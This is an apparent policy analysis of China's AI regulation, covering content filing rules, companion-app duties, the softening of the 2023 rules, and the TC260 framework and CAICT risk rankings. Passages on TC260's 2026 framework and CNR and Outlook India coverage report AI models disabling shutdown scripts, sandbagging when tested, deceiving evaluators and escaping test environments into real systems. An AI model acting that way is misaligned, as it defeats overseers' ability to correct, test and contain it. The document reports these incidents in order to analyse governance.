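### Labels, fines and companions

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* (2025), a review of that year's AI rules, explains that AI-generated content now needs a visible label, such as a watermark, and a machine-readable one in the file's metadata. The review compares these requirements with similar laws in the European Union and California. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have worked on recognising one another's hidden labels.

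The CAC also tightened incident reporting in September 2025, giving ordinary network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator. This is a general cybersecurity rule, but it would presumably cover an AI company whose model caused such an incident on its own network.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 says the state will support AI research, data and computing power while improving ethics rules and risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will do and creates no new duties for developers.

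The penalties changed more. The maximum company fine rose to RMB 10 million, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2025), and individuals directly responsible face up to RMB 1 million. Regulators can now impose more than a warning for a first offence. The company maximum is still only about $1.5 million, or 1.4 percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, so suspension of service is a much more serious threat to a large developer.

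The newest binding rules cover human-like interaction services, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. They took effect on 15 July 2026. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt. Latham & Watkins go through the duties article by article:

- Providers can't offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and parents must be able to block characters and see summaries of use.
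- If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider has to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Users who show signs of addiction get reminders that they are talking to an AI, along with a notice after every two hours of continuous use.
- A service must let people leave when they ask to and can't keep them talking.
- Providers need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

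A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the paperwork before listing the app. The largest fine, for a violation that harms someone's life or health, is RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), far less than most companies would lose without access to the app stores.

These rules include the usual bans on subversion and separatism, but much of the text concerns loneliness, manipulation and children. They also require companies to give up something commercially valuable, because an app that users can't put down brings in more revenue. Officials have accepted that safety will cost Chinese companies money, at least in a part of the industry that matters little to the race with American labs.

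### Counting the duties

The table below sorts 19 of the main duties in these rules by the kind of safety each mostly serves. The classification is a judgement, and splitting the duties differently would give different totals.

| Duty | Rule | Kind of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keep banned content out of answers | Interim Measures | Content |
| Assess and file services that can sway public opinion | Interim Measures | Content |
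| Stop, correct and report illegal content | Interim Measures | Content |
| Screen training data for illegal information | 2025 standard | Content |
| Maintain keywords and test questions, and reach 90 percent | 2025 standard | Content |
| Refuse banned questions and answer the rest | 2025 standard | Content |
| Suspend users who keep entering illegal content | 2025 standard | Content |
| Prevent discrimination | Interim Measures | Product |
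| Use lawful data, with consent for personal information | Interim Measures | Product |
| Protect what users type | Interim Measures | Product |
| Handle complaints | Interim Measures | Product |
| Check models and code for backdoors and security flaws | 2025 standard | Product |
| Label AI-generated content | Labelling rules | Product |
| Report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours | Incident rules | Product |
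| Keep virtual partners and relatives away from minors | Human-like interaction rules | Product |
| Intervene when a user may attempt suicide | Human-like interaction rules | Product |
| Remind users of the time and let them leave | Human-like interaction rules | Product |
| Assess companion services before launch | Human-like interaction rules | Product |
| Put ethically risky AI research through review | 2026 ethics measures | Unclear |

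Seven duties are about content safety, eleven are about product safety and none is clearly about frontier safety, so the rules cover more than censorship. Even in the filing standard, only eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values", and other governments also restrict some of those eight, such as terrorism. These counts don't measure how much each duty matters to a company, which may lose far more by failing one political duty than by neglecting several consumer ones.

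The zero depends less on how one defines the categories. Some existing categories could cover part of frontier safety. For example, instructions for a chemical weapon would surely count as content that endangers national security, and a model that gave them would fail that question. But a model can pass every required test without anyone measuring whether it can carry out a cyberattack or evade human control.

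The unclear case is a set of ethics review measures from the spring of 2026. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in the legal analysis *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe them as turning abstract ethical principles into procedures that can be carried out and checked. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee and review that work, and some high-risk work also needs review by outside experts. Unlike the Interim Measures, the ethics rules can apply before any public service exists. According to Mondaq's review, the 2025 draft listed research on highly autonomous decision-making systems among the work needing expert review. Reviewers could use such a category to ask about loss of control, or they could look only at bias and record-keeping.

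### Open weights and training

The Interim Measures regulate services, and Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that simply releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The Hangzhou start-up wouldn't be answering anyone's questions if it only put its weights on a website.

Chinese legal scholars and people from the industry, including one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation exempts both scientific research and the open release of models, according to *AI Safety in China*. However, they want more caution with frontier models because of the risk of extreme misuse.

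The law may be less settled than that. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who co-wrote the article, had proposed in May 2025 that open-source developers could be exempt from duties such as algorithm registration if they met strict conditions. According to Concordia AI, the conditions included earning no money from the model, publishing a risk assessment and fixing vulnerabilities. Such an exemption would be unnecessary if the duties clearly didn't apply to open-source developers.

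After a model's weights are published, the obligations under the Interim Measures depend on who uses them and how. A bank that runs the model only for its own staff is outside the Measures. Another company that builds a public chatbot on the model becomes the provider and has to file. TC260's 2024 text required such a company to use a foundation model already filed with the regulator, which gave developers a reason to file any model they hoped others would build on. The 2025 standard doesn't include that requirement, although regulators may still expect companies to meet it.

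For models that run on a user's own device, the new standard requires providers to activate the service through official channels, install a module that checks its output, and send updates when the device goes online. A phone maker that controls its software can do this, but it is hard to see how the rules would work for someone who has downloaded the weights and deleted the module.

In practice the gap is narrower for companies that also run a public chatbot in China, because they have to file that service. If the published weights match the filed version, the company has already tested them for the 31 risks. Treating every release of weights as a service would close the gap completely, but it would add less frontier safety than it might appear to. The start-up would test its model on separatism and copyright before publishing it, and could still know nothing about the model's ability to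 write exploits. Draft export controls from October 2026 approach the problem through trade law, and Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that they name self-replication and escape from test environments.

Chinese regulators can ask a service provider how it trained its model, but the rules also give no outside evaluator a legal right to watch the training as it happens. Zhao contrasts this with Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI labs, who would have the same access as employees and could test whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. That proposal isn't law in the United States, so neither country gives outsiders this right.

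A check at launch is early enough for content safety, because a chatbot can't spread illegal content to the public before the public can use it. But a model that escaped its test environment could do damage months before its developer had to file anything. The four-hour reporting rule might then apply, but only after an incident.

### Does a focus on content show indifference?

Legal scholars Zou and Zhang write that the Interim Measures aim particularly at risks to the safety and security of information content. Chinese officials specified how many keywords a company needs for each kind of discrimination but required no test for help with biological weapons, which might suggest that they don't care much about catastrophe.

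The filing standard's history strengthens this argument. TC260's 2024 text told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. This passage was cut during the drafting of the national standard and never restored. The risks can't have been overlooked, because the national standard was drafted from the text that named them.

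But the passage had no test attached, so no company could have failed it. General advice perhaps didn't belong in a standard made up of sample sizes and pass marks, and TC260 has since covered such risks in its non-binding framework. Chinese regulators also tend to write narrow rules for services already on the market, an approach Zhang has described as "small, fast, and targeted" regulation. The deletion shows that in 2025 officials weren't ready to hold companies accountable for frontier risks. They may have thought the risks were remote, or not known how to test for them.

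China's existing system could arguably be extended to frontier risks later. The regulator can already block a launch, companies are used to submitting test results, and inspectors are entitled to see training records. Article 17 requires security assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions" without specifying their contents, so officials could probably add tests without a new law. TC260's 2025 guide to AI emergencies sorts incidents into four levels of severity and sets out how to contain and report them. AI Safety in China argues that this could build capacity for handling frontier risks, although the guide barely mentions them.

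This is plausible for some duties. A 32nd risk covering biological weapons, with 50 questions that a model should refuse, would fit easily into the standard. The pass marks would have to be stricter, because refusing only nine in ten of these requests would be useless as a safeguard. Incident reporting would need only a broader definition of an incident. Inspectors already have the power to ask about dangerous capabilities, but they would need the expertise to understand the answers.

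Testing for the capabilities themselves is harder. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to give it tools and long tasks and work hard to bring out its best performance. A bank of short questions isn't enough. The present system also relies on companies to assess themselves, so a developer could run a weak test and report that it found nothing. Oversight during training fits this system worst, because the filing duty depends on a public service, which doesn't exist yet at that stage. To cover training, officials would have to extend the ethics measures or write new rules.

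There are signs that China's binding rules might come to cover how AI is developed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November 2026 an official from the state planning agency said China intended to embed security measures in the development process. This is still only an intention, and companies are not bound by it.

Chinese law makes companies spend money, refuse users and delay launches to prevent harms that officials take seriously, which undermines the idea that officials treat all safety as a competitive disadvantage. Nearly all of those harms fall on people in China or on the Chinese state, which fits China's own interest in safety better than an interest shared with other countries. This is weak evidence about officials' attitude to foreigners, though, because most countries write consumer rules for their own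 residents.

Foreigners could still benefit from rules that officials write for domestic reasons. If the CAC required models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons as a condition of serving the Chinese public, a developer would probably build the refusals into the model itself, because the current pass mark already applies to unfiltered answers. Anyone abroad who downloaded the same weights would get the refusals too, until someone removed them with further training.

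## How regulators have traded safety against speed

The Interim Measures came out of a partly public argument over how much control a young chatbot industry could bear. The CAC released a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and published the final text in July. Comparing the two texts shows which duties officials gave up when companies objected and which they kept. Nearly all the changes concern content safety and product safety. Neither text required tests for dangerous capabilities, although the draft listed writing malicious software among the reasons for suspending a user.

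### From draft to final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the draft. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, compared its wording with the final version. These are the main differences:

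| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
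| Illegal outputs | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Provider must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None of its own; penalties in other laws apply |

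The draft's accuracy requirements would have hurt developers most. A language model learns patterns in text and cannot check whether a sentence is true, so developers could not have guaranteed true answers. Kimball Chen raised this problem in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of reactions to the draft, and expected Chinese companies to spend more than Western ones on checking data and outputs. In the same collection, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, predicted that Chinese developers would struggle to assemble datasets big enough to keep pace with foreign rivals. But she also thought the rule might push them to build better filters, which could become an advantage.

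The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) puts the likely delay at months, because early Chinese models learned from internet text that included material censored in China. The article doesn't give the basis for that estimate. It also says the draft requires training data to reflect "core socialist values", but in the translated text that clause covers only what a model generates. A delay of months is still plausible for a company that had to rebuild its dataset, and it would have been serious for an industry already behind the Americans.

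Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, argue that the common translation of the scope clause is misleading, and that the draft already applied only to services for the public. If they are right, the final text merely confirmed an existing exemption for research. The deleted fine was at most about $15,000. The final text also dropped a duty to verify users' identities, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes that providers may still have to do this under other rules. Dropping the ban on profiling, however, did weaken users' privacy.

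The final text tightened political control slightly. It added harm to the nation's image to the list of banned content and made users as well as providers responsible for respecting the list. Sun and Zeng's later comparison in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* adds that inspectors can now ask for the training data itself, whereas the draft required only descriptions of it. News, publishing and film got separate treatment, which could mean licences and checks before release, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023).

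Officials later brought back part of the data rule in a form that companies could accept. The filing standard limits illegal or unhealthy material to 5 percent of training data, whereas the earlier rule required companies to guarantee that the data was clean.

### Who asked for the changes

Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other AI companies among those whose comments seem to have shaped the final text, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry and other authorities. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments while Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. At least one change in the final text can be traced to seven scholars, who proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could influence public opinion.

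The economy probably helped the companies' case. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. ChatGPT's release had also just shown that Chinese developers were behind. The state planning agency, which is responsible for growth, was the second of seven agencies to sign the final rules, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat that position as a sign of influence, since Chinese ministries care a great deal about signature order.

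The CAC approved a version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. That timing suggests it offered little resistance, although other agencies may have changed the text afterwards.

Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who later proposed exemptions for open-source developers, titled an analysis of the rules with a phrase common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The word for "security" is again *anquan*, which also means "safety." On this view, slow growth is a security risk, so an official can loosen a safety rule and claim to be protecting safety. Official language is therefore a poor guide to whether regulators favored safety or speed.

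### What the rules have cost

Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, is the best-known case of a Chinese company losing time to regulation. Baidu opened it to invited users about a month before the draft appeared. Abiri reports a six-month wait, but for most of that time there were no final rules to comply with. Sun and Zeng write that by 4 September, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly filed their algorithms and received approval. Baidu was mostly waiting for officials to decide what the rules would be, which happens only once, so its wait is not evidence of how long a developer waits today.

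Baidu also lost fewer customers by waiting than a company in an open market would have. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) reports that the authorities stopped Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms in early 2023. They later had Apple remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. So OpenAI couldn't easily take Baidu's Chinese users during the delay, and domestic competitors needed approval too. But Baidu did lose months of feedback from ordinary users, which OpenAI was collecting elsewhere.

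According to Singer and Sheehan, companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Interim Measures applied for only the last four and a half months of 2023, so the annual totals exaggerate the increase. If all 64 filings date from those months, the rate rose from about 14 a month to about 20.

Singer and Sheehan take the rise as a sign that the CAC had become confident about controlling models' output. It could also mean that more companies applied. The counts leave out applicants that failed, gave up or were still waiting, so they don't measure how hard it is to get through. The services counted could also include small apps built on someone else's model. Still, 302 services were filed in less than a year and a half, which suggests that the licensing system wasn't severely restricting the industry.

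Companies also need staff and paperwork to comply. Lawyers cited by Angela Zhang found the security assessment for chatbots notably stricter than the one for ordinary online services, requiring more detail and more time. When Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI rules was a substantial burden and that regulators might not always find the company compliant, The New York Times reports.

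A share prospectus is weak evidence of cost, though, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors don't seem to have been very worried by the risks. The listing valued Zhipu at over $6 billion, and by mid-July the company was worth about ten times as much.

Regulators did some of the clearest damage to Chinese technology companies before the chatbot rules. Between 2020 and 2022 officials halted Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Angela Zhang writes that this erratic policy deterred investment and kept new companies out of consumer technology. None of these actions was about AI safety, and they frightened investors largely because nobody could predict the next one. A published standard with sample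 sizes and pass marks has nearly the opposite effect, because companies can see in advance what they have to meet.

For the later period, causes are hard to separate. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan attribute investors' caution to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, without estimating how much each contributed. Abiri cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which concluded that effects on competitiveness are generally small. That research measures outcomes, but rules about factory emissions may affect companies' costs differently from rules about chatbot answers.

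### The postponed AI law

Singer and Sheehan describe the State Council's retreat from its promised AI law as part of the wider turn toward development. By late 2025 the legislature still left room for such a law in its plans but did not treat it as urgent, according to AI Safety in China.

A choice of growth over safety is one plausible explanation for the postponement, but there are others. Lawmakers may be waiting because China's legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences acknowledges this disagreement, although he wants legislation soon and leads one of two groups of scholars who have written model laws.

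A general law would not necessarily be stricter than the present rules, either. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the other group's 2024 proposal (Zhang, Yang and others), would make developers, providers and users liable for misuse in various situations. But it would also let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. The Interim Measures require them to respect intellectual property, so companies would have benefited from this part of the proposal.

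The delay matters more for frontier safety, because a CAC regulation is a modest legal basis for stopping a company's research. Zhou argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have a "safety valve", the power to suspend, under strict conditions, the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

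By spring 2026 both groups were paying more attention to catastrophic risks. Zhou's institute outlined changes for a fourth version of its model law that would require developers to monitor and assess the risk of systemic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. These duties would extend to AI agents. The other group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, called for technical safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

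Concordia AI thought these proposals made a future law more likely to cover extreme risks, but saw no clear sign of whether or when one would pass. Scholars can influence legislation, as they did in 2023, but they were then asking officials to remove burdens that companies also wanted removed. A duty to prevent catastrophes would need support from officials willing to overrule some of the same companies.

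### Advice about agents, orders about content

Official warnings about the OpenClaw agent began on 5 February 2026, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. The emergency response team's warning and the lobster manual followed in March. The response team then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, while TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the agent safely.

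All of this was guidance. The head of the National Data Administration used the episode to argue that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator", in effect asking for a better product. Officials may not have wanted to slow down a popular tool that promised to make people more productive.

Speed may be another reason. Agencies can publish a warning in days, whereas the CAC took more than four months after ChatGPT's launch to produce even a draft regulation. Advice also suits this kind of risk fairly well, because people who install an agent that leaks data mostly endanger their own and have a reason to listen. It would work less well on people whose agents endangered strangers.

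Officials have been much stricter about content. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audit companies' models, focusing on whether the models answer politically sensitive questions appropriately. Angela Zhang recalls that in April 2018 ByteDance's news app Toutiao was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended whatever users liked without judging whether it was true. The authorities made the company add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values.

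A fatal accident can also make regulators stricter. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve certain self-driving systems in 2025 and were already preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary sensors. That March, three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. The New York Times reports that regulators then slowed the approvals. China was moving faster than any other country in this industry, so the delay was not trivial.

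### Which duties give way

These decisions support two main readings. Regulators may relax safety whenever growth requires it, or they may relax general duties but stay strict on political content.

| Decision | Relax for growth | Hold firm on politics |
|---|---|---|
| Softening the generative AI rules, 2023 | Fits | Fits |
| Making chatbots wait for the rules, 2023 | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Postponing the AI law | Fits | Neither way |
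| Requiring labels on AI content, 2025 | Doesn't fit | Fits in part |
| Slowing self-driving approvals, 2025 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Advice on OpenClaw, 2026 | Fits | Fits |
| Limits on AI companions, 2026 | Doesn't fit | Mostly doesn't fit |

Angela Zhang makes a strong case that Chinese regulators have put growth first. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to restrict them, and American chip controls have made it more reluctant. She argues that the Interim Measures gave the public little protection and served mainly to signal the government's support for the industry. She thinks this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But she also points out that China was the first and only country to require something like a licence before a chatbot's launch, which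 is hard to reconcile with leniency.

In Singer and Sheehan's version of this reading, policy moves in cycles. Officials tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear it, as in 2020–22, and loosen it when they feel behind and growth is weak, as in 2023. This explains the earlier periods well. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, though, China has had impressive models and a weak economy, conditions that favor opposite policies. The theory then fits almost anything officials do, and Singer and Sheehan say that Beijing has become harder to predict. The labels and the limits on companions at least show that a weak economy doesn't prevent new rules.

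The political reading explains the 2023 changes better because it accounts for what regulators kept in the text as well as what they removed. It needs some qualification, because the ban on subversive content is absolute but the filing standard lets a model fail on one in ten answers before filtering. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, since a chatbot's bad answer reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions. Officials seem to have kept their aim but become more flexible about how perfectly companies must meet it.

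Neither reading explains the car approvals or the companion rules. Like political content, those cases could provoke public anger inside China. Angela Zhang's account is consistent with this explanation, because she says that AI's social harms, such as job losses and discrimination, had not yet become serious threats to stability. An official who worries mainly about stability would be strict about political content from the start, and about cars once people had died.

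Sun and Zeng write that the 2023 draft was partly a response to incidents abroad that Chinese media reported widely, including suicides after conversations with chatbots. This gives some support to the prediction that a country behind the leader will learn from the leader's accidents.

For frontier safety, this pattern suggests that officials would impose costly precautions soon after a frightening incident but hesitate to do so before one. Angela Zhang warns that lenient regulation could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. Waiting works tolerably well for risks that cause small accidents first, such as AI agents that leak data, but poorly for biological weapons or loss of control, where the first serious accident could be very large.

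## What official guidance and leaders' speeches say

Chinese officials have written a good deal about possible AI accidents, which they can do even when they hesitate to impose costly precautions before one happens. Guidance and speeches require almost nothing of companies, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would give up for safety. They are better evidence of which dangers officials have noticed and how officials rank them. The texts cover every kind of safety, but the biggest changes since 2024 concern frontier safety.

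### Three editions of one framework

TC260 has released an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Each of the three editions lists AI risks, pairs them with remedies and includes advice for people who build and use AI. All are guidance, so a developer that ignored them would break no rule.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the framework's first edition to a declaration and its second to an instruction manual. The table shows only what stands out in the third edition, which keeps many of the earlier risks.

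| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks named** | Unexplainable models, biased data, data leaks, deepfakes, help with nuclear or biochemical weapons, job losses, self-aware AI beyond human control | Much the same in more detail, plus flaws in open-weight models and their misuse | Self-improving AI, models that deceive evaluators or leave test environments, rogue agents, unsafe robots, automated cyberattacks, loss of chip supplies through export controls |
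| **Measures asked for** | General principles and countermeasures | Kill switches and watermarks, more than 30 guidelines for the stages from development to use, a way to grade risks | Testing at every stage, supervised trials of new products, a management scheme for agents |
| **Who must act** | Mainly developers, service providers and users | The same, plus industry bodies and the regulators of each sector, who should adapt the grading scheme | Companies, from design to retirement; government, for rules and monitoring; industry bodies, for sharing cases and warnings |

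The September 2024 edition already mentioned catastrophic risks, including weapons and AI beyond human control, and the September 2025 edition added detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters recommended keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The drafters also warned that criminals could easily turn open-weight models into malicious ones, but proposed only a more thorough assessment of inherited security flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

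TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes more concretely how a model might escape control. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and that people should be watchful in case its speed and direction outrun human control. The framework later warns that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, hide its real abilities, refuse instructions or "actively deceive evaluators" (主动欺骗评测人员).

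A box in the text describes three kinds of incident that the industry has reported. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems outside it. TC260 doesn't name any company, but the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. This is roughly what one would expect from a country that learns from the front-runner's accidents, although so far it has produced only a paragraph of guidance and no required test.

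The framework's principles are broad enough that an official could cite them in support of nearly any decision. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, calls preventing risk the starting point and the goal. It wants regulators to leave new products room for mistakes, but it also wants timely action against risks to human survival and research toward shared norms for catastrophic risks.

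Official guidance is somewhat clearer about what companies should do. The state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says they should build safety requirements into every step, including design and development. That would cover training, which the filing system largely misses. TC260 also blames unreliable safeguards partly on too little safety work during training.

CNR quotes Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, describing a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators recheck or spot-check them. This would fix a weakness in the present rules, which rely on self-assessment. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said some of the necessary tests don't exist yet. He wants regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and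 weak guardrails. He didn't mention tests for deception or escape, which are harder to build.

The longest new part covers agents, in nine of the 48 pages of the framework's Chinese text. According to an opinion piece in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its credentials should end when it is retired. The piece compares this to managing an employee. Many companies would want these measures anyway, because an agent with too many permissions can damage its owner's files long before it threatens anyone else.

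### Who the framework is for

The passages on catastrophe may be diplomacy if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, and some evidence suggests it does. TC260 publishes an official English translation, and it presented the first edition as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The day after the third edition appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

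Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the 2025 edition was mainly for readers in China. TC260 released it at a domestic event, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have been a better place to reach a foreign audience. The drafters came from the country's leading technical institutes and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. For the third edition, the state news agency Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) similarly lists research institutes and companies among those involved, along with two bodies close to the CAC. That edition came out shortly before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, but the earlier editions also came out in September, so the timing is weak evidence that it was meant for foreign readers.

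Parts of the framework also become standards, which gives Chinese readers a practical reason to take it seriously. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

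Guidance can probably become binding quickly, but officials have been selective about which guidance does. Labeling AI content went from guidance to obligation within a year. TC260's 2024 filing text also warned about weapons and self-copying AI, but the national standard dropped those warnings. A risk's appearance in the framework shows that experts persuaded the drafters to include it, but not that they persuaded a regulator to enforce rules on it.

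### How CAICT ranked the risks

Lists like TC260's are hard to use as evidence of priorities because they include both runaway AI and inaccurate personal data within a few pages. CAICT, which is attached to the industry ministry, suggested an order of priority in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, the order is based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

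CAICT gives high priority to severe harms that are likely and already occur in current systems. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries because they are common but less severe. It gives "medium-low" priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. CAICT rates the severity of this risk as very high, but considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

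CAICT's method is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should do next year, but it can badly underrate rare disasters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that data leaks will cause 50 units of harm over the next decade, and that a loss of control has a 1 percent chance of causing 100,000. The expected harm from losing control is 1,000 units, 20 times as much, yet the method could still rank the leaks first. It also counts some of the same doubt twice, because the technology's immaturity is one of the main reasons to think a disaster unlikely.

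CAICT's report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although the think tank's president had earlier stressed the importance of these risks. It treats cyberattacks as a serious risk, and CAICT tested whether coding models would help with them. The report also had some government backing. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security among the author affiliations.

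In the foreword, CAICT describes AI development as a flywheel and argues that the industry can grow sustainably only if the flywheel has a "safety core". So the medium-low ranking doesn't mean that CAICT sees safety in general as a burden. But CAICT bases its case for safety on the health of the industry, and an industry can look healthy for a long time while a rare disaster becomes more likely.

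A little over nine months later, CAC official Wang Lihong sounded more worried. On 1 September 2026, Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

The CAC and CAICT have different jobs, so this doesn't show that one institution changed its mind. But a model breaking out of a test was mostly hypothetical in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had happened to a well-known company. By CAICT's criteria, that kind of failure should now rank higher for both likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT's ranking of the more distant scenario, a self-aware general AI, could reasonably stay the same.

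Chinese officials also worry about American models that work as intended. In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong hacking abilities, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security. The escaped model Wang fears would endanger everyone, which gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but a hacking tool that a rival controls gives China a reason to strengthen its defences and perhaps build one of its own.

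### From the Third Plenum to Xi's Shanghai speech

Documents from the top leadership give much less detail. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered subjects such as disaster relief and food safety. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi spoke of AI's unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted laws, policies and ethics rules, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan combined a campaign to spread AI through the economy with another call for better laws and ethics rules.

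Much of this wording has become standard. TC260 used the phrase about monitoring, warning and response in its 2026 framework, and Guo Jiakun repeated "safe, reliable and controllable" that September. Ministries can take the repetition as a sign that AI safety is an acceptable subject to work on, but it doesn't show how much growth the leaders would give up for safety. Changes in the wording are more informative, because officials choose these words carefully.

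Xi's language on AI safety changed in July 2026, when he gave the keynote address at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of reactions to the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi mentioned "loss of control" (失控). He had raised the danger in January while discussing future technologies in general, but she knows of no earlier case in which he applied it specifically to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that safety used to get a dutiful line near the end of leaders' remarks, but this time Xi placed AI's risks and the need for early warning prominently.

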